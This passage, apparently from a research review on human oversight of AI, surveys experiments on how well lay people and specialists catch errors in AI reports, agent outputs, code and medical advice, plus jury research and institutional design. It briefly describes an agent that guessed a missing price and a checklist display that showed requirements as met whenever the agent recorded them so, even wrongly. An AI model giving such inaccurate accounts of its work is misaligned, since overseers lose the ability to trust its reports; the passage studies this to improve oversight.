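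The people in these cases deserved some blame. The operators made the accident worse, and the safety driver may have been watching a phone. But Elish argues that they got more blame than their degree of control warranted. This doesn't always happen. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. Elish suggests that timing helped, because the public heard about the overdoses only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish chose these cases to explain the idea, so we can't use them to estimate how common the pattern is.

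The two Tromsø officials who stepped down don't fit it well, because they were in charge of the people and checks that failed. A councillor who had voted for the plan because they trusted those checks would fit better. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they can't prevent. This concern applies to any law that puts a named person in charge of an AI system.

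One remedy is to hold people responsible only for what they can control. Councillors would be responsible for the aims and for asking where the evidence came from, and an analyst for the method. Gaube and colleagues also want to spread oversight across several roles, with domain experts reviewing borderline outputs and developers watching for problems that appear over time. But spreading responsibility can make it harder to assign. Elish notes that so many programmers and executives worked on the Therac-25 that it was hard to say which individuals were responsible.

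### Building institutions on distrust

Johann Laux, a co-author of Gaube and colleagues' framework, starts from the assumption that some overseers will be incompetent or have bad incentives. Democracies already make this assumption about people in power. They hold elections, separate powers and let citizens go to court because office-holders may fail, and these safeguards give citizens better reasons to trust the government. Laux would apply six principles of the same kind to AI oversight:

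- **Justification:** institutions explain why they use an AI system and provide evidence that its overseers can do their job.
- **Periodical mandates:** outside auditors rotate, so that they don't come to depend on the companies they audit.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bias or self-interest to determine the result.
- **Limited powers:** no single oversight body controls everything, and others can check its work.
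- **Accountability:** people affected by a decision can appeal or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the public can see how the oversight works and how well it has performed.

The demand for justification would change current practice most. A council would have to show that a councillor's signature makes a report safer, rather than assume it. This would include showing that councillors asked to judge only sources and values can recognise a bad source or a hidden value choice.

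The principles can conflict. Rotating auditors protects their independence but wastes the experience they have gained. Collective decisions also help less than they seem to. Laux notes that two people are too few to gain much from combining their judgments. A majority vote among three people who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 65% of the time, but only if their errors were unrelated. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes, and Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as individuals did.

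Laux expects the six principles to work more reliably against bad incentives than against incompetence. They could stop a consultant or a developer from capturing a panel of councillors. But a panel that follows all six could still approve a report that counts the same employees twice, unless someone with the staffing data points out the error.

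## What non-specialists catch and miss in AI analysis

Many errors are visible in the text a lay reader receives, unlike the double-counting of Wellington's staff. Several recent experiments have measured how many visible errors people find.

*Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) describes the experiment closest to a councillor's reading of a report. The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development, used marketing data at least once a month and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each read an AI system's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales at an imaginary television company, and every answer had at least one flaw. The AI had written and run code to produce the answers, but participants saw only a plain-language account of its methods and results, which the researchers had checked against the code.

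The conditions favoured catching flaws. Each task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants restated the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings, and the three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, participants caught none of the flaws consistently. Only one of the ten noticed many of them, and all ten missed some that were safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision.

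One question was how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI tested only $1,000. Only five of the ten participants pointed out that testing a single price can't show which price in a range is best, though seeing this requires no knowledge of statistics.

Another question was which model best predicted sales. The AI compared two and chose the one with the lower mean squared error, about 134 million. This is the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales, so predictions were typically off by around 11,600, but the answer included nothing to compare that with. A chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results". A marketing associate saw no "obvious deficiencies" in the same answer and liked the plan of testing two models against each other, but did not ask how well it had worked.

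Participants were worst at noticing what was missing. Nobody named the variables the AI should have added to its sales predictions. Most didn't notice that the AI had explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, although the effect of holidays on sales is basic marketing knowledge. The Tromsø parents who noticed the thin local analysis therefore look less typical, but they were reading about their own children's schools and may have cared more than the participants, who were paid $8 to read about an imaginary company.

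Everyone in this experiment received the warning, so the results can't show whether it helped. In a different experiment, on a classification task, 93% of the people who had received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who had not (*Warning people about the risk of AI error*). But remembering afterwards that there were errors is easier than catching a particular one in time.

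### Clearer steps and more options

Virk and Liu suspected that readers missed the AI's decisions because they were buried in paragraphs, or accepted them because they couldn't think of alternatives. They ran a second survey with 18 people of the same background and a new set of AI answers. This time they divided every answer into clearly marked steps. In half of the answers each person read, they also listed two alternatives to each step.

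Eight of the nine people who saw the steps but no alternatives noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with four of the nine who saw both. The samples are very small, and chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between eight of nine and the original five of ten about one time in seven. The steps didn't help much with any other flaw. People who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, but not the flaws the alternatives pointed to, so seeing alternatives may just have made them think harder.

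Setting out the steps takes almost no effort, so a council could reasonably ask for it on this evidence. Listing alternatives needs more care. A councillor can easily compare two school plans with their journey times, but many of the alternatives in this survey were other statistical techniques, and two participants said they were too technical.

Every answer was flawed, so the surveys could not measure how often people would object to a sound one. Some criticisms were mistaken. One manager thought the AI should have used more data to test its model than to build it, which is the reverse of normal practice. Sending a report back for a reason like that would delay it without improving it.

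### Reviewing an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching several websites, and then reports a result. A reviewer can check the result or go through the record of the steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of such reviews, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants had some experience with agents, and the tasks were mostly everyday searches that they could have done by hand, so they were better placed to check the work than most non-specialist overseers.

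In the first study, the agent had to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the right figure. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

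The second study compared three ways of summarising what an agent had done. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But the format may matter too. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable, as the marketing associate did, and a flowchart shows the process but doesn't show how well the agent carried out each step.

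For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and compared it with the agent's ordinary log. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and could use a web browser. Their accuracy was 73% with the log and 77% with the new display. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each, and that accuracy differed only because they rejected two right answers with the log and none with the new display.

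With the new display, people who caught an error did so faster (in 230 seconds instead of 271), but those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale). The green ticks on the checklist may partly explain this confidence. The display showed a tick whenever the agent had recorded a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong. A councillor has the same reason to be wary of a report that comes with its author's own list of completed checks.

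Participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed a mistake elsewhere. One participant said they could check individual facts but had to trust that the agent's search was complete.

### Advice that takes seconds to check

People also accept wrong answers that they could test almost immediately. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents. Most people think of ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

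Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered seven such puzzles each. Most could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% right. People who had it got 71% right when it was accurate and about 32% when it was not. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

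In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot under this limit rejected 28% of its wrong answers and 33% of its right ones, so they weren't telling the two apart. But the difference from the untimed group was not statistically significant.

The third experiment was more encouraging. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without rewards or feedback, and also followed slightly more of its right ones. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and they got 63% right with the chatbot available, about the same as the 64% they got on a puzzle without it.

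Shaw and Nave combined money with feedback, so their experiment can't show which mattered. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied the feedback separately. Participants discussed five difficult two-choice questions with an AI adviser for up to five minutes each. With feedback after every question, an adviser that was always right persuaded people 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. People who never learned the answers didn't become more suspicious of an adviser that had been wrong every time.

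The researchers had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so participants had little knowledge to check the adviser's claims against. A councillor reading about an unfamiliar subject is in the same position and may wait years for feedback. Jones and colleagues also found little advantage for advisers who argued for the truth, except when participants were already very confident. This fits Carro's results for single consultants.

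Even when people can see an AI's failures, they may adjust slowly. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Someone who expected the same failure rate and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents. The actual bids averaged 27, 24 and 21 cents. The tool's value fell by about 20 cents but bids fell by only six, though participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may also have doubted their own skill. Whether the tool had failed on the simplest or the most complex diagrams made no significant difference. The researchers had expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more,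 because they make a tool's performance harder to predict.

An overseer who can't judge an output can still say so and refer it to someone else. AI advice may discourage this. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people become less willing to admit ignorance when they have AI advice, even if the advice is wrong and they have a financial reason to be accurate.

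### Medical and legal advice

Many people already judge AI health advice without a doctor present. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3, an early language model, answer patients' questions from an online health service. Four doctors graded the answers for accuracy. In one experiment, 96 lay people read a mix of these answers and doctors' answers without knowing who had written them. They judged 95% of the accurate AI answers to be valid, 87% of the inaccurate ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. But the inaccurate group included some answers that doctors had merely doubted, so accepting one was not always a clear mistake.

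Readers did much better in Denecke and Gabarron (2026), *But it sounded confident*. In this survey, 115 people read 15 short chatbot exchanges about five common health complaints. The two researchers labeled the advice right in ten exchanges and wrong in five, without having a clinician confirm the labels. On average, 58% of readers disagreed that the wrong advice was accurate, compared with 14% for the right advice.

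Some 77% of readers rejected the wrong advice about heartburn, but only 42% rejected it for chest pain, and 42% for a headache with disturbed vision. Most adults know something about heartburn, while the other two complaints can be signs of something dangerous. Lay readers may therefore be least reliable where mistakes are most dangerous, but five pieces of wrong advice are too few to establish this. People who felt more confident about understanding health information did not trust the chatbot significantly more or less. Disclaimers had mixed effects, and a confident or hesitant tone made little difference.

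Direct tests of whether lay readers can find errors in AI legal advice are scarce, apart from the law questions that Recchia's participants answered. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) instead measured people's willingness to act on legal advice. When participants didn't know who had written the advice, they were more willing to act on the AI's than on a lawyer's. A separate group could tell the two apart better than chance. Participants weren't asked to look for errors, so the preference doesn't show that they had chosen worse advice, but it does suggest that a lay reader's willingness to act on advice is a poor substitute for checking it.

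### Would these checks improve decisions?

Four of the studies included both right and wrong outputs, so they give a hit rate and a false alarm rate. The last column of the table uses the rule from the opening section to show what share of outputs would have to be wrong before a check at these rates increased the number of correct decisions.

| | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Share that must be wrong |
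|---|---|---|---|
| **Shekar and colleagues** (AI medical answers) | 13% | 5% | 28% |
| **Shaw and Nave** (first experiment, after consulting the chatbot) | 20% | 7% | 27% |
| **Denecke and Gabarron** (medical advice) | 58% | 14% | 19% |
| **Shaw and Nave** (with rewards and feedback) | 42% | 8% | 16% |
| **Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues** (ordinary log) | 54% | 8% | 13% |

In every row, people were more likely to reject a wrong output than a right one, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But if one output in ten is wrong, none of these checks would lead to more correct decisions than accepting every output. The checks could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does more harm than rejecting a right one. Leaving aside the reader's time, it would have to do about 1.4 times as much harm in the last row and about 3.5 times as much in the first. A wrong output that led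 to a school being closed would easily meet either condition.

These figures probably overstate how well lay overseers catch errors. Between a third and a half of the outputs in these experiments were wrong, and people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare.

### Whether people and AI fail on different questions

A lay overseer is most useful on questions that the AI gets wrong and the overseer would have got right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these are, using 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, factual research, long texts and the detection of deception. More than 420 lay people answered them, as did GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. On the test questions, excluding one group that the model found too easy, the model was right 69% of the time and the lay people's majority answer was right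 50% of the time.

The AI was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions. The other figures imply that the AI was right and people were wrong on about 28%. So when only one of them was right, it was the AI about three times out of four. Someone who always knew which to believe could have gained almost nine percentage points over the AI alone. The best rule the researchers found, which relied on how confident the AI and the people were, gained 0.4 points, and the study was much too small to show whether that gain was real. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding when to ask a person.

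The researchers then tried to help people with the questions on which the AI was least confident. People who saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% for people without help. The AI alone got 37.7%, which was within one question of the helped group's score on the 122 questions tested. Help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On the others, the 5.3-point gain was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from adopting right answers, with little sign that people got better at catching wrong ones. People also tended to settle on the AI's first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when the second was right.

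In another version, the AI split each question into about nine parts and passed the ones it was unsure of to people. This raised accuracy by 10 points on factual research, 25 on questions about long texts and 18 on a set of very hard academic questions. It lowered accuracy by 42 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The gain on long texts probably owes little to human judgment, since the AI passed only 0.5% of the parts of those questions to people.

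Splitting the questions didn't help at all with detecting deception. The AI divided a conversation by subject, such as gardening advice, and didn't include a question about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. This left out the question that people could help with most. In one of the three sets of deception questions, people working without help did slightly better than the AI, and they tended to recognise manipulation while the AI recognised technical threats. A council that lets an AI system decide which parts of a report need human attention risks leaving out the questions people are best at answering.

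Xu and colleagues had people answer questions, whereas an overseer usually reviews finished work. A stronger model would also leave fewer errors to catch, and the study can't show whether lay people would recognise the remaining ones.

### What people catch, by kind of error

People are most likely to catch an error they can see in the work itself, such as a single price where the question asked for a range. About half of the readers still missed that error until the researchers set out the steps. People are worse at judging a method, partly because a sensible plan reassures them about its execution. They rarely notice what is missing. Most of the people who might have asked about the holidays, the untested variables or the gaps in an agent's search didn't notice them.

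None of these experiments planted an invented source to see whether readers would look it up, although invented sources are the main kind of error on public record. Most of the tasks took minutes and had no consequences for the participants. No participant reviewed a long report over several weeks, discussed it with colleagues or phoned an expert, as a councillor can. To test how well a council checks reports in practice, researchers would have to give councillors a full-length report with a false reference, a double count and a missing comparison, and let them review it in their usual way.

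## Would a specialist do better?

Lay readers miss many of the errors in AI work. Specialists might catch more, but if specialists miss the same errors, a lack of expertise can't be the whole problem. The best test would give the same flawed outputs to specialists and laypeople and count how many each group rejected. Few researchers have done that; most have compared professionals with more and less experience, or measured how professionals cope when an AI adviser is wrong.

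### What training and experience add

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age. The cadets weren't aircraft specialists, but they had military training and some teaching about AI. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

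In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to answer the question, cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The reason for the difference is less clear. In the practice rounds, the cadets classified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. Someone who can recognise a hostile aircraft has more reason to stand firm than someone who is guessing. But the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so the cadets' training may have helped in other ways. For example, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively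 tested, while this description had almost no effect on the public.

According to the paper, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would mean training did nothing to reduce excessive distrust. That figure is doubtful because only about half of the trials contained correct advice, so people would have had to reject it nine times out of ten. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

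The effect of skill on checking is easier to see in programming. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python complete six short tasks with an AI coding agent. They set the agent up to produce correct code in two tasks, code that visibly failed in two, and code with a silent defect in two. A silent defect broke one of the task's requirements but passed the automatic checks that every participant had to run. They warned participants in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

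Participants readily noticed the visible failures and had to deal with them, because they couldn't hand in their work until the checks passed. But they fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). When they missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five in 79% of cases.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the defects. The pattern resembles the one among the radiologists in Dratsch's mammogram study, whose full results *Augmentation or erosion?* gives by level of experience:

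| | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Programmers:** silent defects fixed | 17% | 39% | 57% |
| **Radiologists:** mammograms rated correctly despite a wrong suggestion | 20% | 25% | 46% |

The programmers' figures are rough because only six were beginners and seven were advanced. Still, the most experienced group in each study did at least twice as well as the least experienced, though it failed about half the time. A medical education review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

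### Where a skilled check breaks down

In one programming task, the agent's code was supposed to calculate how much a member owed, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task would not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced what participants did in each of the 71 attempts with a silent defect. In 65 of them, participants made some check beyond the compulsory one, so few were simply lazy. But in 23 attempts the check was generic, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In 40, participants tested something that mattered for the particular task, and 35 of these attempts produced evidence of the defect. Five times, the participant had the evidence on the screen but didn't realise what it meant, and four times they understood it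 but failed to repair the code.

Most failures therefore happened before participants had to interpret any results. In about half of the attempts, they never ran a test that could have exposed the defect. This may also explain why they stayed confident, since a test that can't detect a defect gives no sign of it.

After three tasks, participants learned how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but they chose more relevant tests and understood the results better. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A visible failure also seemed to make people more attentive, though perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so the result needs repeating.

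Experienced professionals describe similar shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents at work. The developers reported difficulty reviewing code that an agent had written, and one way they coped was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They know that tests can be incomplete, but they were looking for a level of checking that took a manageable amount of time and effort.

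### When the right answer is in plain view

A specialist may also leave an error uncorrected when finding it takes no skill. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark one student exercise each. The teachers saw five answers, a list showing which were correct, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned each teacher to be told that the proposed mark came from a colleague or from an AI system.

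When the proposed mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers and regions, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the gaps were 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, which is not a statistically significant difference. Teachers were therefore more willing to let a mistake stand when they thought it was an AI's, but only if it hurt the student.

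Teachers who believed they were correcting a colleague also stayed far from the fair mark. The proposed mark was three points away from it, and their own marks were, on average, still almost half that far away in the harsh case and nearly two-thirds in the lenient one. Some of this may have been deliberate. Teachers commented that they consider illness and family circumstances when they grade, and many people would hesitate to give a student 2 out of 10. Others may not have tried very hard, since the only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. None of these reasons involves a lack of subject knowledge.

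The reason the AI label mattered is uncertain. Megalokonomou says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". But on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague even when its mark was harsh, which fits this explanation poorly. The label had a clear effect among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology, though these groups may not have differed from the rest. Dissanayake's programmers who had used AI agents more were no better at fixing silent defects. So a council may gain nothing by picking its most enthusiastic AI user to check AI reports.

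### Doctors with a wrong adviser

Medical trials use tasks closer to specialists' daily work, such as answering patients. Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with a reply drafted by AI, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal with them adequately, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. That is a success rate of roughly 25% to 35%, within the range that lay readers reached in other experiments, though the tasks are too different for a fair comparison.

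*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan that tested whether training in AI protects doctors against its errors. The 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors in both groups looked at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

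Doctors given the flawed recommendations scored 73% for the quality of their reasoning, and those given sound ones scored 85%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered recommendations, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each flawed case. Every doctor had taken the course, which may have reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without AI.

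Doctors can be misled by a bad adviser even when they see the results of following it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, had 105 doctors treat 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly sorted the patients into those who were highly sensitive to a new drug and those who were not. In fact, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors learned after each decision whether the patient had recovered, yet they gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They rated the drug at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both.

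By following the label, doctors produced results that seemed to confirm it. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the first group would recover and 48% of the second, simply because more people in the first group got the drug. To notice this, a doctor had to compare treated and untreated patients within each group, but the average doctor left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. The same pattern had misled lay participants in an earlier version of the experiment. Medical knowledge is of little use with an invented disease, so the experiment mainly tested how doctors learn from results, and their training seems to have given them little protection against this mistake. A council could make a similar mistake if it gave more money to schools that an AI system had rated as promising, then took their better results as proof that the system was right.

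Explanations don't solve the problem for people with medical training either. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. Explanations had a similar effect on lay users of chatbots.

AI can help specialists overall even if some of its advice is wrong. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, doctors classified deposits in the arteries of the neck from written reports. With help from the AI model DeepSeek-R1, junior doctors made their most common mistake 21 times instead of 88. They went from a right answer to a wrong one in 33 of 800 readings, or about 4%.

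The balance was less favourable in one part of the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. The experts' estimates of the share of tumour cells improved on average, but it often matters more whether the share is above or below 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI help, the expert followed the AI from one side of that threshold to the other. The change corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

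The experts generally moved their estimates towards the AI's, whether this made the estimates better or worse, though they moved less when the AI's advice was poor. Those with longer careers relied less on the AI, but Rosbach and colleagues didn't test whether they were better at choosing when to keep their own estimates.

### When the specialist is the weaker partner

A specialist can know far more than a layperson and still perform worse than the AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's own.

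A likely reason is that the better partner is also better at judging when the other is wrong. If so, an overseer's success depends on how their skill compares with the system's on that task, and a specialist's advantage can disappear when a better model comes out.

The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers many more experiments, including ones with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in the earlier review. The new estimate is uncertain enough that the gap may not have grown. Results also varied widely between experiments, so some combinations probably do better than either the person or the AI alone.

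Doctors have sometimes diagnosed less accurately than the AI they were using. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Like many lay participants in other experiments, the doctors with access would have done better by accepting the model's answers.

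In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), seeing an AI's predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average, because they gave the predictions too little weight, the opposite of automation bias. They also treated their own reading and the AI's as independent evidence, when the two overlapped. Contextual information about the patient, which the AI didn't have, did help. A person with information that the AI lacks can be worth consulting even if the AI is better at reading the scan.

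In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists, who presumably had less to learn from them. When the suggestions were biased, the less experienced doctors lost much of the benefit. This suggests that the people who gain most from an AI adviser may also depend most on its accuracy.

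### How much expertise a checker needs

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field. People with interactional expertise can't do that work, but they have spent enough time with specialists to discuss it with them and follow their answers. Collins acquired interactional expertise by studying gravitational-wave physicists for many years. When physicists compared his written answers to technical questions with a physicist's, they couldn't reliably tell which were his.

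A non-specialist overseer by definition lacks contributory expertise but may have interactional expertise. A finance officer who has sat through years of staffing reviews but never carried one out might still know to ask whether a count includes vacant posts. That question could have exposed the double count in Wellington if someone with the data had answered it.

The programming experiment suggests that this may be enough for much of the checking. Testing a charge against an equal refund requires understanding refunds but not Python, so a bookkeeper could have proposed the test and had someone else run it. Contributory expertise is necessary when the error is visible only in the code itself, or when the only way to settle the matter is to redo the work.

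But interactional expertise takes years to acquire, and Collins and Evans don't think people can get it from reading alone. A councillor who has studied a briefing note doesn't have it. We also don't know how many AI errors people with interactional expertise would catch, because these experiments sorted participants by training or experience and didn't look for people who could discuss a field without working in it.

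Full expertise is most useful when the specialist has something to check the output against. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in medicine, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician who was in the room can compare the note with what was said. Even then, omissions are harder to spot than mistakes, as they were for the marketing staff who didn't think of holidays.

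Expertise often gives people their own answer, or at least an idea of where to look, but it doesn't guarantee that they will look. Judges know how to look up a case, yet some have issued rulings containing AI errors. A council that hires a specialist to review its AI-written reports should provide the underlying data and ask which errors the specialist's tests could have found.

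## What jury research shows

Psychologists have spent about thirty years testing whether jurors can judge expert evidence. They write the expert's testimony themselves, so they can give two groups the same trial and change only the quality of the science. This gives their experiments an advantage over many experiments with AI.

Much of this work began with *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 decision in which the US Supreme Court made trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of court. If some got through, the justices expected cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof to limit the damage. In *Making Science Clear in Court*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, the psychologist Margaret Kovera recalls that researchers had previously studied whether experts influence jurors, and that after *Daubert* they began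 to ask whether experts should have that influence.

A mock juror is a research participant who reads or watches a simulated trial and gives a verdict. In several of Kovera's experiments, the trial is about sexual harassment at work, and a psychologist testifies about a study of how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour towards women. Some participants get a version in which the study is sound, and others get the same text with a few details changed that give the study a known flaw. If people can detect the flaw, those who get the flawed version should rate the study lower and side with the expert less often.

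This design tests whether people notice a bad method, which is slightly different from noticing a wrong answer, because a badly run study can still reach a true conclusion by luck.

### Which flaws jurors notice

McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) tested whether 248 people eligible for jury service could recognize three flaws in a study. The first was a missing control group, which leaves no comparison to show whether the result would have happened anyway. The second was a confound, an additional difference between the groups being compared that may explain the result. The third was experimenter bias, in which researchers who know what result to expect unintentionally steer participants towards it.

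People rated the study lower when it had no control group, but not when it had a confound or experimenter bias. None of the flaws changed their verdicts. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010) reports the same pattern in the ratings of 223 people who read about a child sexual abuse case in which the defence expert had studied witnesses' memory.

A juror can spot a missing control group by asking "compared with what?", a question people also ask about shop discounts and diets. Spotting a confound is harder because the juror has to think of a rival explanation, as the marketing staff in Virk and Liu's survey had to think of the holidays. But even a missing control group isn't obvious to everyone. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, describes an experiment in which people who enjoy effortful thinking understood this flaw better than people who don't.

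A courtroom setting may make people less critical of scientific evidence. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors* summarises research in which mock jurors criticised such evidence less when it was presented in a trial than when they read it outside one. They may have assumed that a judge had already checked it. Councillors could easily assume that someone had already checked a report from their own staff, but in Tromsø that assumption would have been wrong.

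Jurors who see a weakness in expert testimony may not act on it. In *The effects of evidence-based expert testimony on perceptions of child sexual abuse*, people rated testimony based on research above testimony about a supposed syndrome in abused children. They also rated the syndrome testimony above a plainer version, although both rested on clinical intuition. Their verdicts did not consistently follow these ratings. This can be reasonable, because a juror can dismiss the expert's study and still believe the other witnesses.

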